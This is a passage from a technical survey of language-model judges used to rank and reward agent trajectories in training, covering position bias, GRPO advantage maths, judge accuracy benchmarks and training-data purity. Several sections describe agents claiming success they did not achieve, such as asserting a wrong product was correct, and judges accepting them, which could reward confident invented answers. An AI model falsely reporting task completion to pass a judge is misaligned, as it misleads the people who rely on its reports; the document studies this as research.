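The one direct measurement of position bias on agent runs comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who randomised the order of each pair. In one training run, the judge preferred the first trajectory in about 60% of comparisons and the second in about 40%. If the content of the runs decided every choice, each position should win about half the time, so the 20-point gap suggests that position decided at least a fifth of the comparisons.

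The true share could be much higher, because a preference for the first position on some pairs cancels a preference for the second on others. This happened with GPT-5-mini, one of the summary judges. With the article first, it chose the first summary about 52% of the time, which looks almost neutral, but 27% of its choices flipped when the order changed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4.1-mini. The first answer won on 17 of 29 questions, which is compatible with chance, although 24 of the 29 individually showed a significant position effect.

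The same caution applies to whole-group rankings. In 15,000 rankings of five responses, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found that the response in each position was ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected without position bias. This suggests little bias on average, but doesn't show that a ranking would stay the same if the responses were reshuffled. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) tested reshuffling on recommendation lists and found that removing the average skew was not enough to make the rankings consistent.

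Scoring each run separately removes the effect of candidate order, but the order of items within the prompt can still affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order of the items in the scoring rubric. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in the study, reordering them changed the top-ranked response in 21% to 38% of cases.

Randomising the order, as Agarwal and colleagues did, stops position from favouring any run on average, but the position effects remain as noise in the rewards. Judging each pair in both orders and adding the scores, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues did, cancels most of the effect but doubles the number of judgements. A whole-group prompt has no fix that needs so few judgements, because four runs can appear in 24 different orders.

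Zarei and colleagues found that letting the judge reply "equal", on its own, increased inconsistency in six of eight combinations of judge and layout. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the winner changed between the two orders or if the judge replied "equal" in only one of them. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 used "equal" for only one pair in 1,200, but its inconsistency rose from 53% to 70%, so the presence of the option changed its other choices.

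The option to answer "equal" did help when the judge also wrote an analysis of each summary before comparing them on separate criteria. Together, the two changes cut inconsistency by 44% to 65% compared with judging on the same criteria without either. The judge then replied "equal" in both orders for 51% to 67% of comparisons and named a consistent winner in only 9% to 29%. The study had no human ratings, so we can't tell whether the summaries were that close in quality or the judge missed real differences. Either way, most comparisons would give no reason to prefer one run over the other in training.

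### From scores to advantages

GRPO converts the rewards within a group into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Here r_i is the reward of run i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes runs with positive advantages more likely and runs with negative advantages less likely, and larger advantages have more influence. Suppose the agent attempts a task three times:

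| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.327 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.016 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.356 | 0.84, 0.56, −1.40 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The standard deviation here divides by the number of runs, as in the formula in *FairJudge* (2026). Dividing by one less than the number of runs would give 1, 0 and −1 for each of the top two rows, so the two rows would still match. In the bottom row, the formula as written divides zero by zero. Many implementations add a small constant to σ, which makes the advantages in that row zero.

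The top two rows show why an uncalibrated judge can be usable. The judge can be harsh on one task and generous on another, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. The spacing between scores still matters, so the first and third rows have different advantages despite having the same ranking. The statement in OpenPipe's documentation that only the relative rankings matter is therefore slightly too strong.

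The second row is also the source of the problem. Suppose all three runs on the Betts question fail. One reports something Glenn did in 1982, another describes the wrong politician, and the third gives up. The judge gives them correctly low scores of 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08. GRPO then rewards the run about 1982 exactly as strongly as it would a real success. An answer key would give all three a reward of 0, and the group would have no effect on the policy.

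Rewarding the best failure can help. The run about 1982 did find the right politician, and if it ranked first for that reason, the policy learns something useful. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained one agent that at first won none of its comparisons with the reference plans on a place-search task. After 160 training steps, it won 71% of them. With only an answer key, the policy would learn nothing until its first success. But if the best of three failures ranked first because it invented a confident answer, the policy learns to do the same.

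The same thing happens with high scores. Three correct runs with scores of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.91 also get advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so GRPO penalises the last one as heavily as a complete failure. This is reasonable if the run wasted several searches, but less reasonable if its answer was only slightly shorter.

### Whether comparing is easier than scoring

The case for accepting this drawback is that relative judgments are easier to make. OpenPipe gives this as one of RULER's two main ideas, and *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) calls relative comparison "often a more natural and reliable judgment format". But Gallego argued in 2023 that two outputs for the same prompt tend to be of similar quality, which may make them hard for a model to rank. The flipped verdicts on near-identical summaries support Gallego's argument.

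Experiments on agents favour comparison over single scores, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. In its best configuration, the tournament-trained travel agent won 41.8% of its comparisons with the reference plans. An agent trained with GRPO on single scores won 16.4%, no more than before the reinforcement learning. Some of this 25-point gap may come from the tournament judge having more information, since it read the reasoning and tool calls as well as the answer, while the judge for the single scores read only the answer.

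Agarwal and colleagues kept the text the same but replaced the pairwise judge with one that labelled each complete run "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Refusal of harmful tasks fell from 87% to 79%, and the success rate of attacks hidden in tool outputs rose from 33% to 44%. When they repeated the pairwise training six times, the results varied enough that the fall in refusals could be due to chance, but the rise in successful attacks probably wasn't. The replacement judge was also about as coarse as a judge can be. With only two labels, all four runs in a group often get the same one, and the group then has no effect on training.

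Rezaei and colleagues also found that comparison was easier for their models, but the models were identifying new criteria for a checklist rather than choosing the better response.

Comparisons seem to train better agents than coarse labels do, but it's much less certain that comparisons are more accurate. Comparing runs cancels an error that affects them all equally, such as scoring every travel plan too high, but not a preference for longer plans.

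Ranking can amplify noise too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that GRPO turns tiny, random differences between ratings into full-sized advantages because it divides by σ. Their method converts each run's rank, counted from 0 for the best, into a reward of 1 − rank/(n − 1), and *ArenaFlow* (2026) uses the same formula. Four runs therefore always get rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, even if they are equally good. Ranking is an improvement only if the comparisons are less noisy than the ratings.

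### When less accurate verdicts train better policies

Comparisons may help mainly because they produce fewer ties. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) offers some support for this, although it tested open-ended answers to medical and scientific questions, not agent runs, and did not test rankings. The researchers trained two small models with GRPO on eight answers per question. A judge with either 3 billion or 20 billion parameters marked each answer against a checklist. The researchers varied how the judge gave its verdicts, then measured the accuracy of the verdicts and the quality of the trained models.

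The first variant replaced true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. With the larger judge, the ratings were less accurate than the verdicts in all four settings, but policies trained on the ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. With the smaller judge, the ratings were more accurate in three of four settings, but the policies scored higher in only three of eight comparisons.

Ratings reduced the share of tied answers in all eight settings, which probably explains the larger judge's result. Suppose two answers each meet four of five criteria, but one meets them much more fully. True/false verdicts give both 0.8, while ratings can separate them. GRPO can't learn to prefer one of two tied answers, but it can learn from even a fairly noisy distinction between them. For the smaller judge, the extra distinctions may have been mostly noise.

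The differences are often small. On HealthBench, for example, one policy scored 0.164 with ratings and 0.158 with true/false verdicts, and the second score had a standard deviation of 0.014 across repeated runs. The accuracy figures also rely on a majority vote of three stronger models rather than on human judgments, and one of those models graded the trained policies. The study is good evidence that higher accuracy does not always mean greater usefulness, but weaker evidence about which format to choose.

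Zhang, Li and colleagues also tested whether the judge should write its critique before or after the verdict. Putting the verdict first trained the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons and gave the most accurate verdicts in five of eight settings, so accuracy and usefulness for training mostly agreed here. Common practice is the opposite, and the 2023 ranking prompt, RULER and the pairwise prompt for refusals all put the explanation first. The advantage of putting the verdict first was clearest with the smaller judge, perhaps because a mistaken critique led to a mistaken verdict. A strong model comparing several long trajectories might still need to write out its reasoning first, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

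Checking all the criteria in one call was cheaper, but accuracy fell in seven of eight settings and the policy improved in only six of 16 comparisons. The smaller judge also became more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list.

### Thresholds and added rewards

A threshold can stop a group of failures from producing a winner, depending on how it is applied. AgentTune caps the judge's score at 0.2 if an answer shares no vocabulary with the retrieved text. This helps when another run in the group is well grounded, because the capped run then ranks below it. But the cap doesn't change scores of 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, which are already below it, so the top run still gets an advantage of 1.22.

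A gate that sets low rewards to zero solves the problem. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, which covers a library of training environments, describes a gate that sets the reward to zero when a score, such as the share of software tests passed, falls below a cut-off. If all three runs fail the tests, all three rewards are zero and the group has no effect on training. However, the policy also can't learn anything from the best of the failed runs.

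Another reply is to add a second, independent reward to the judge's score, which RULER allows. Suppose a program awards 1 point for a correct answer, and the judge wrongly gives the only correct run 0.1 and the two incorrect runs 0.9 and 0.5. The totals are 1.1, 0.9 and 0.5. The correct run now comes first, with an advantage of 1.07, but one of the incorrect runs still gets a positive advantage of 0.27. If all three runs are incorrect, the program adds 0 to each and the judge alone determines the advantages. The added reward can therefore correct the judge when it ranks a failure above a success, but it can't stop the best of three failures from getting a positive advantage. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that in the opposite case, where the judge gives every run the same score, the other reward alone determines the ranking within a group.

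The way developers combine rewards can also change the ranking. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains judges and not agents, normalises each reward within the group before adding them, so that a reward with a wide spread doesn't dominate the total. In a ranker, this could put an incorrect run first. Suppose the correct run gets 1 for correctness and 0.08 from the judge, while two incorrect runs get 0 for correctness and 0.12 and 0.10 from the judge. Simply adding the rewards gives 1.08, 0.12 and 0.10, so the correct run ranks first. Normalising each reward first, with equal weights, gives the correct run 1.41 − 1.22 = 0.19 and the better-scored incorrect run −0.71 + 1.22 = 0.52, because the 0.04 difference in their judge scores now outweighs the difference in correctness.

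Developers could also leave out the division by σ. The three failures would then get advantages of 0.02, 0 and −0.02 and would barely change the policy, while scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would get advantages of 0.4, 0 and −0.4. But calibration would matter again, because if a judge gave narrowly spaced scores on a difficult task, a real success on that task would get a smaller advantage.

The gate has a similar weakness when there are no tests or answer key. The developers then have to base the cut-off on the judge's scores, but a RULER score won't work because it depends on the other runs in the group. They need a separate judgment of whether each run succeeded, which is the absolute judgment that ranking was supposed to avoid.

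## How often untrained judges misjudge a trajectory

A gate like this works only if the judge can tell a successful run from a failed one. Since 2025, several teams have measured how well prompted models do this by comparing their verdicts on recorded agent runs with human labels. In most tests, the judge gives a verdict on one run at a time. In a few, it grades runs, compares them or assesses single steps, which is closer to what a ranker does.

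### Success or failure on computer tasks

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of these tests. In it, 27 models judged 1,019 recorded runs of computer-use agents, which operate a computer or phone by looking at screenshots and clicking, typing or running commands. The agents used Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models and worked on websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows for up to 100 steps. They succeeded in 440 runs and failed in 579.

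Three annotators labelled each run independently after reading every screenshot, thought and action. All three agreed on 75% of the runs, and two senior reviewers settled the rest. The annotators had to fail any run in which the agent gave a correct answer without finding or checking it on the computer. For example, an agent would fail the Betts question if it relied only on its memory that John Glenn orbited the Earth in 1962. The judges' prompt contained the same rule.

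The judges were vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Each received the task, the full text of the agent's thoughts and actions, and the last five screenshots, and returned a short explanation and a verdict of success or failure. Like a zero-shot ranker, they had no fine-tuning for the task, but they judged one run at a time.

The table gives percentages for eight of the 27 judges. Success recall is the share of true successes that the judge accepted, and failure recall is the share of true failures it rejected.

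| Judge | Accuracy | Success recall | Failure recall | Accuracy, hard subset | Failure recall, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 59.2 | 45.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.9 | 95.5 | 79.2 | 54.8 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9 | 73.0 | 92.2 | 63.0 | 77.3 |
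| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 96.8 | 69.0 | 39.4 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4 | 99.8 | 46.3 | 31.1 | 1.5 |
| Always answering "fail" | 56.8 | 0 | 100 | 69.7 | 100 |

Opus 4.8 came first, but it led GPT-5.5 by only about two runs. Longer reasoning made little difference to the best judges' scores. GPT-5.5 rose from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest setting. Sun and colleagues describe 90% as a common working threshold for a training reward, but they give no evidence for it. These scores aren't bad by human standards, since two annotators agreed with each other on 83.3% of runs before the senior reviewers stepped in.

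The hard subset contains 284 runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. The average judge was right on 52% of them. The best judge, Opus 4.8, reached 69.7%, but a judge that always answered "fail" would do equally well, because 198 of the runs failed. Opus 4.8 was still more useful than that, because it recognised about 70% of the successes and about 70% of the failures, while always answering "fail" would miss every success.

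The accuracies imply that Opus 4.8 misjudged about 105 runs, about 86 of them in the hard subset and about 19 among the other 735. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, misjudged about 22 of those 735, so nearly all of the improvement from GPT-4o to Opus 4.8 was on hard runs. A judge's accuracy in training will therefore depend heavily on how many of the agent's failures look like successes.

### False positives and false negatives

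A false positive is a failed run that the judge accepts, and a false negative is a successful run that it rejects. Pooling the judges, Sun and colleagues report about three false positives for every false negative, and about two for the strongest judges. The recalls they publish for the 27 judges imply an even higher average ratio, above four to one. A strong model sorted the errors by type, and people checked the result. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge had accepted a run that stopped short of the goal, typically because the agent claimed to have finished. For example, several judges accepted a run in which the task required the agent to run "git status", although the command never appears in the terminal.

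Untrained judges are often lenient, but developers can't assume that an untested ranker will be. GPT-5.2's recalls imply about 119 false negatives and only 45 false positives. This contradicts Sun and colleagues' claim that accepting an incomplete task was every judge's most common error, making up at least 48% of its mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) also found, on 931 phone runs with human labels, that some judge models are too strict and others too lenient.

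When a judge selects training data, the most useful figure is precision, the share of accepted runs that succeeded. In OSReward, about 14% of the runs that Opus 4.8 accepted had failed, as had about 30% of those that GPT-4o accepted. These shares also depend on how often the agent succeeds. If Opus 4.8 had the same recalls on an agent that succeeds on only one run in five, about a third of the runs it accepted would be failures.

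*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) had already reported low precision for an earlier generation of judges. Experts on web agents labelled 1,302 runs on five sets of web tasks, by agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. On a sample of the runs, a second expert agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time. None of the 12 prompted judges reached 70% precision. GPT-4o came closest, with 69.8% precision and 83.1% success recall.

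Lù and colleagues conclude that an agent trained on the accepted runs "will learn to generate incorrect trajectories" for a substantial share of tasks, but they didn't train an agent to test this. The models are also out of date, and the OSReward results suggest that precision has since improved considerably.

### Why judges accept failed runs

Sun and colleagues argue that judges rely on the agent's own account of what it did, so a confident closing claim can mislead them. To see what drives the verdicts, they changed the input one part at a time. Removing the text of the thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Removing only the thoughts lowered it by 1.8 points and changed 11.6%. Showing three screenshots instead of five, or replacing some of the last ones with the first, moved accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5% to 7%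 of verdicts. Increasing the number of screenshots from one to 16 produced no trend either. Every judge saw at least one screenshot, so these results don't show that judges could do without them.

Lù and colleagues found something similar when they always gave GPT-4o mini the agent's thoughts and actions but varied what it saw of the final web page. Its precision was 64.5% with a screenshot and 60.7% with no view of the page. Adding the page's accessibility tree, a text outline of its contents, to the screenshot lowered precision to 62.1%.

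These experiments show that judges depend on the text, but they don't show that it misleads them. Accuracy fell when the text was missing, so on balance the text helped. The actions seem to have been more useful than the thoughts, and a search query or command is evidence of what the agent did, not just a claim. A more direct test of whether the text misleads judges would change only the agent's closing claim and measure how many more failed runs they accepted.

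The evidence that agents deceive judges comes mostly from individual cases. In one web task, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one. The judge agreed. In another task, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" it. The first mistake could come from trusting the agent, but the second looks more like careless reading of the task, since the agent had only said that it found the cereal.

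*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on coding agents. Judges decided whether a patch, a proposed change to a program, fixed a software issue, and for a random selection of patches they also saw the agent's final message. Li expected the message to make judges accept more failed patches, but it had no detectable effect on any judge. The agent's claims may matter more when the judge has less to check them against than a complete patch, such as five screenshots that show only part of what happened on a computer.

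Warning the judge isn't enough to prevent these errors. Every judge's prompt in OSReward included a warning that the action history "may incorrectly claim success or failure" and that listed actions might not have worked. Sun and colleagues suggest explicitly asking the judge to verify that the task is complete, but they didn't test this.

### When the checking program is wrong

Web benchmarks usually come with a program that decides whether each task succeeded. These programs have the opposite weakness, in that they reject many valid runs. On AgentRewardBench, they accepted only 55.9% of the successful runs, though 83.8% of the runs they accepted had succeeded, a higher share than for any prompted judge. Exact text matching is one cause, as it was with the HotpotQA answer key. One program rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because only the park's name by itself counted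 as a match.

This affects measured success rates, shown here in per cent for one of the five sets, WebArena:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Checking programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 64.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 50.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 18.4 |

The experts found that GPT-4o succeeded more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but both automatic methods reversed the order. The judge overestimated Qwen2.5-VL's success rate by 19 points and the other agents' rates by five to nine. With fewer than 100 tasks per agent, the exact gaps are uncertain, but a judge's leniency evidently depends on which agent produced the trajectory. This should matter less for ranking trajectories than for comparing agents, because the candidates for one task usually come from a single policy.

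Judges also seem to be more lenient toward stronger agents. Li compared three judges' verdicts with test results for 35 public coding-agent submissions on 250 software issues. Even for the same issue, the judges accepted more failed patches from stronger agents. In a follow-up with eight configurations of another coding agent on the same issues, the rank correlation between an agent's capability and its rate of falsely accepted patches averaged 0.94. The study is observational and can't establish the cause, but stronger agents' wrong patches may well look more plausible.

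### Long runs and repeated verdicts

The clearest evidence on length comes from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks in which a program checks each result. Sun and colleagues pooled the verdicts of eight judges and found that 88% of the judges' disagreements with the programs were false positives, where a judge accepted a run that the program had failed. On runs longer than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of failed runs that the judges accepted rose from 20% to 37%.

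The judge's verdicts were compared with those of OSWorld's programs rather than human labels. If these programs reject valid runs as the web programs do, some of the apparent false positives were correct verdicts. The drop may also partly reflect difficulty, since long runs tend to come from harder tasks. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to the five-screenshot limit, because the end of a long run may not show whether the earlier parts worked. That is plausible, but they found no consistent benefit when they tested up to 16 screenshots, so simply showing the judge more may not help.

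A judge can also give different verdicts on the same run. When Sun and colleagues reran the same judges on the same runs with random sampling (a temperature of 0.7), 6% to 9% of verdicts changed. Overall accuracy stayed about the same because the changes went in both directions. The changes therefore hardly matter for an evaluation, but they matter more in training, where each verdict affects its own run. If the changes are independent, the chance that at least one verdict in a group of four runs changes on a rerun is roughly 22% to 31%. The main results used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word. This removes the variation from sampling but doesn't make arbitrary verdicts on borderline runs more accurate.

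### Grading and comparing runs

A judge that can tell successes from failures may still order the successes poorly, which matters to a ranker whenever several candidates succeed. Sun and colleagues tested this with the 440 successful OSReward runs. Annotators graded each run on alignment (whether the agent did nothing beyond the user's request) and efficiency (whether it wasted few steps).

The judges' grades were evaluated with two measures, macro-recall and AUC. Macro-recall averages how often a judge recognises each grade correctly, so grading every run too generously lowers the score. AUC depends only on the order of the grades and is the probability that a better run gets a higher grade than a worse one, with ties counting as half. A judge that gives every run the same grade scores 50% on both.

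| Judge | Macro-recall, alignment (%) | Macro-recall, efficiency (%) | AUC, average of both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.7 | 68.2 | 66.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.9 | 68.7 | 65.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.2 | 62.6 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47.6 | 71.4 | 60.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6 | 61.5 | 55.8 |

The two best judges got the order right about two-thirds of the time, slightly better than their grading, where their average macro-recalls were 63.5% and 60.8%. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that judges can detect some of the differences between runs but set their grades at the wrong level. The advantage is small, however, and Gemini 3 Flash doesn't have it. Alignment was the weaker of the two qualities because judges gave nearly every run the top grade, and only 59 runs deserved a lower one.

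The judges graded each run alone, and the AUC compares runs of different tasks, so this doesn't directly test a ranker. A ranker compares several attempts at the same task, which might make a wasted step easier to detect.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *Aligning Agents via Planning*. Their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, contains 1,171 pairs of text-only trajectories by agents that call software tools. Both trajectories in a pair have the same task and tools, and the judge has to choose the better one. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

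Of 12 general-purpose models, Qwen-Plus had the highest average accuracy, 69.96%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 followed within a point and a half. Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, reached 67.4%, so size made surprisingly little difference. An average near 70% conceals large differences between tasks:

| Judge | Single-turn planning, easy (%) | Multi-turn planning, hard (%) | Refusing unsafe requests (%) | Recovering from errors (%) |
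|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 84.6 | 68.8 | 55.9 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 79.5 | 61.6 | 75.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.1 | 47.5 | 78.4 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5 | 83.9 | 45.8 | 84.8 | 69.4 |

GPT-5 was the best judge of refusals, but it did no better than chance on hard multi-turn planning, where it scored 45.8%. That category has only 73 pairs, too few to show that GPT-5 was worse than chance. A developer choosing a ranker would still do better to test it on the intended task than to rely on its average score.

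These figures need some care because the reference labels, unlike those in OSReward and AgentRewardBench, came from a panel of three language models, with further model checks. Two people then compared 291 of the pairs and agreed substantially with each other (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance, was between 0.71 and 0.86), but this doesn't show how often they agreed with the panel. The researchers also made the pairs difficult on purpose. About 30% of the trajectories contain deliberate changes, some of them small edits that spoil a good run. A ranker might do better on ordinary samples from one policy if some candidates are obviously bad, or worse if the candidates are nearly identical.

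The judges' mistakes followed recognisable patterns:

- When a task needed no tools, they often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls to one that answered directly.
- After a tool error, they gave credit for repeating exactly the same failed call.
- When the user changed the request partway through, weaker judges preferred the agent that carried out the original plan.
- When an agent refused an unsafe request, they preferred the excuse that it lacked the right tools to a refusal on grounds of policy.

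The first pattern would reward a search agent for unnecessary searches. The 2023 ranking prompt specified "minimal steps", which might counteract this, but nobody has measured whether it did.

Long inputs were a problem here too. Accuracy held up below 4,000 tokens, but several judges did worse than chance beyond 32,000. Wang, Hu and colleagues suggest that comparison makes this worse because the prompt has to hold two complete trajectories. The problem could be greater still for whole-group prompts, which hold four or more. However, the average pair is well below 14,000 tokens even in the longest category, so the result beyond 32,000 tokens probably depends on few examples.

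The benchmark doesn't show whether comparing runs is more accurate than scoring them individually, because the general-purpose models only made comparisons. The researchers' warning that the same models would be fragile when scoring single runs is a conjecture.

### Judging single steps

The 2023 ranker judged steps, and a judge that is accurate on whole runs may still misjudge steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the three newer models of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. It divided 305 long desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, such as opening a file or adding a slide, that the agent must complete in order. The recorded runs average 55 steps. For each step, annotators marked which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. This produced 67,264 labels.

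The judge received the entire run in one request, with a screenshot for every step. Only the GPT-5.6 models accepted requests of this size, so the study has no results for Claude, Gemini or open models as step judges. The table gives macro-F1 scores at the highest reasoning effort. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages it over the possible answers, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common one. The human column gives the scores of a second person who labelled the same steps independently.

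| Question about each step | Human | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 97.7 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 | 62.0 | 58.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 | 69.2 | 52.8 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 93.3 |

All three models were nearly as good as a person at recognising a completed subgoal. Over whole runs, Sol got the final status of 94.1% of subgoals right, against 95.6% for the second person. This looks much better than the verdicts on whole computer tasks, perhaps because "save the file under this name" is easier to check than a long instruction with several parts. A prompt that breaks the task into subgoals could also help a ranker, but the subgoals must be right. Here a language model wrote them and people corrected them.

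Judging progress matters most for choosing a step, and even Sol scored nearly 20 points below a person on it, even though Sol, unlike the 2023 ranker, could see what happened after each step. But a ranker only has to decide which of several queries is best, and none of these benchmarks has a judge choose among candidates for the same step.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that progress is sometimes a matter of opinion. If an agent adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, a judge could reasonably say that it made progress or that it didn't. But the second person scored 94.1 on the same question, so ambiguity explains only a small part of the gap.

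Feasibility was the weakest point. Sol scored 61.9, while a judge that called every subgoal feasible would score about 46. The annotators marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of steps, for example because the menu option the agent was looking for did not exist. Sol did so in 9.7% of steps without reasoning and in only 5.1% at the highest effort. More reasoning made Sol better at recognising progress and completion, but also more likely to judge an impossible subgoal feasible.

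## How a wrong choice enters the training data and the trained agent

A judge's recalls and the agent's success rate determine how many failed runs enter the training data. In the simplest case, developers record a pool of runs, a judge selects some of them, and the developers fine-tune the agent once on the selection.

### The share of good runs in the training data

Let p be the share of runs in the pool that succeeded. TPR, the true positive rate, is another name for success recall. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that the judge accepts, or one minus failure recall. The judge rightly accepts a fraction p·TPR of the pool and wrongly accepts a fraction (1 − p)·FPR, so the purity of the training data, which is the judge's precision on this pool, is

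purity = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Suppose 300 runs in a pool of 1,000 succeeded. Sun and colleagues measured a success recall of 92.7% and a failure recall of 87.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. At those rates, it would accept 278 successes and 86 failures, so the purity, or share of accepted runs that succeeded, would be 278/364, about 76%. Qwen3-VL-30B would accept almost every success but also 376 failures, so its purity would be only about 44%.

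| Judge | Successes accepted, of 300 | Failures accepted, of 700 | Purity at p = 0.5 (%) | Purity at p = 0.3 (%) | Purity at p = 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 278 | 86 | 88 | 76 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 219 | 55 | 90 | 80 | 51 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 299 | 376 | 65 | 44 | 17 |

GPT-5.2 is a less accurate judge than Opus 4.6 (83.9% against 89.5%), but it produces purer data because most of its errors are false negatives. It also discards 59 good runs that Opus 4.6 would have kept. A developer with plenty of recorded runs can probably accept this loss, but one who paid a lot for each run might not.

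The same formula in terms of odds shows why harder tasks make a judge's data worse:

purity / (1 − purity) = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR

Selecting runs with Opus 4.6 multiplies the odds of success by about 7.5, and selecting them with Qwen3-VL-30B multiplies the odds by about 1.9, whatever the odds were before. If only one run in ten succeeds, even the data Opus 4.6 selects is mostly failures. The judge may also get worse on harder tasks. On Sun and colleagues' hard subset, Opus 4.6's recalls dropped to 72.1% and 65.2%, which multiplies the odds by only about two and gives a purity of 47% at p = 0.3. That subset was selected to be hard to judge, so these figures are pessimistic for difficult tasks in general.

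Purity can be high overall but low on hard tasks. Suppose half of the runs come from easy tasks with a 50% success rate and half from hard tasks with a 10% success rate. The runs that Opus 4.6 accepts have an overall purity of 76%, but 72% of them come from the easy tasks, and more than half of the accepted runs from the hard tasks are failures. The agent therefore gets few good examples and many bad ones on the tasks where it most needs to improve.

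Training data that includes some failed runs can still be useful. Only 44% of the runs Qwen3-VL-30B accepts are successful, but that is higher than the 30% in the pool, so an agent that copied the accepted runs perfectly would succeed more often than before. By this simple reasoning, a judge's errors shrink the improvement but don't reverse it as long as TPR is larger than FPR. The weak point of this reasoning is the assumption that all failures are equally harmful.

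### Choosing a winner from every group

A ranker that has to pick a winner for every task adds bad data even if it ranks perfectly. Suppose the agent attempts each task four times and each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success. All four attempts fail on 0.7⁴, or about 24%, of the tasks, and the ranker has to choose a failure. A perfect ranker's purity is therefore 76%, the same as in the table for Opus 4.6, which does make mistakes. With a success rate of 10%, the perfect ranker's purity is 34%.

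Purity is considerably higher when the judge can reject a whole group. Suppose Opus 4.6 judges the four runs separately and the developers keep one that it accepts. If they drop the tasks on which it accepts no run, about 16% of the total, the purity is 76%. If they instead keep a rejected run from each of those tasks, the purity falls to about 64%. The real figures would probably be worse, because tasks differ in difficulty and failures are therefore concentrated in the same groups.

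### Random errors and shared biases

The ranker can also pick the wrong candidate when the group contains a good one. To see how much quality this loses, suppose the quality of candidates follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The ranker gives each candidate a score equal to its quality plus an independent random error from the same distribution.

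A perfect ranker would choose a candidate with an average quality of 1.03 from a group of four and 1.77 from a group of 16. Call this average m_n for a group of n. The noisy scores have twice the variance of quality, so the highest score averages √2·m_n. Only half of that variance comes from quality, so the expected quality behind a score of s is s/2. The winner's average quality is therefore

√2·m_n / 2 = m_n / √2

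The noisy ranker's gain is 0.73 with four candidates and 1.25 with 16. Noise reduces the gain by about 29% at any group size, so the noisy ranker needs about nine candidates to match a perfect ranker's gain with four.

A ranker with this much noise orders a random pair correctly 75% of the time. The best general-purpose models reached about 70% on the pairs of agent runs that Wang, Hu and colleagues collected. Under the same noise model, that accuracy corresponds to gains of 0.61 for four candidates and 1.04 for 16. The conversion is rough because those pairs were not ordinary samples from one policy.

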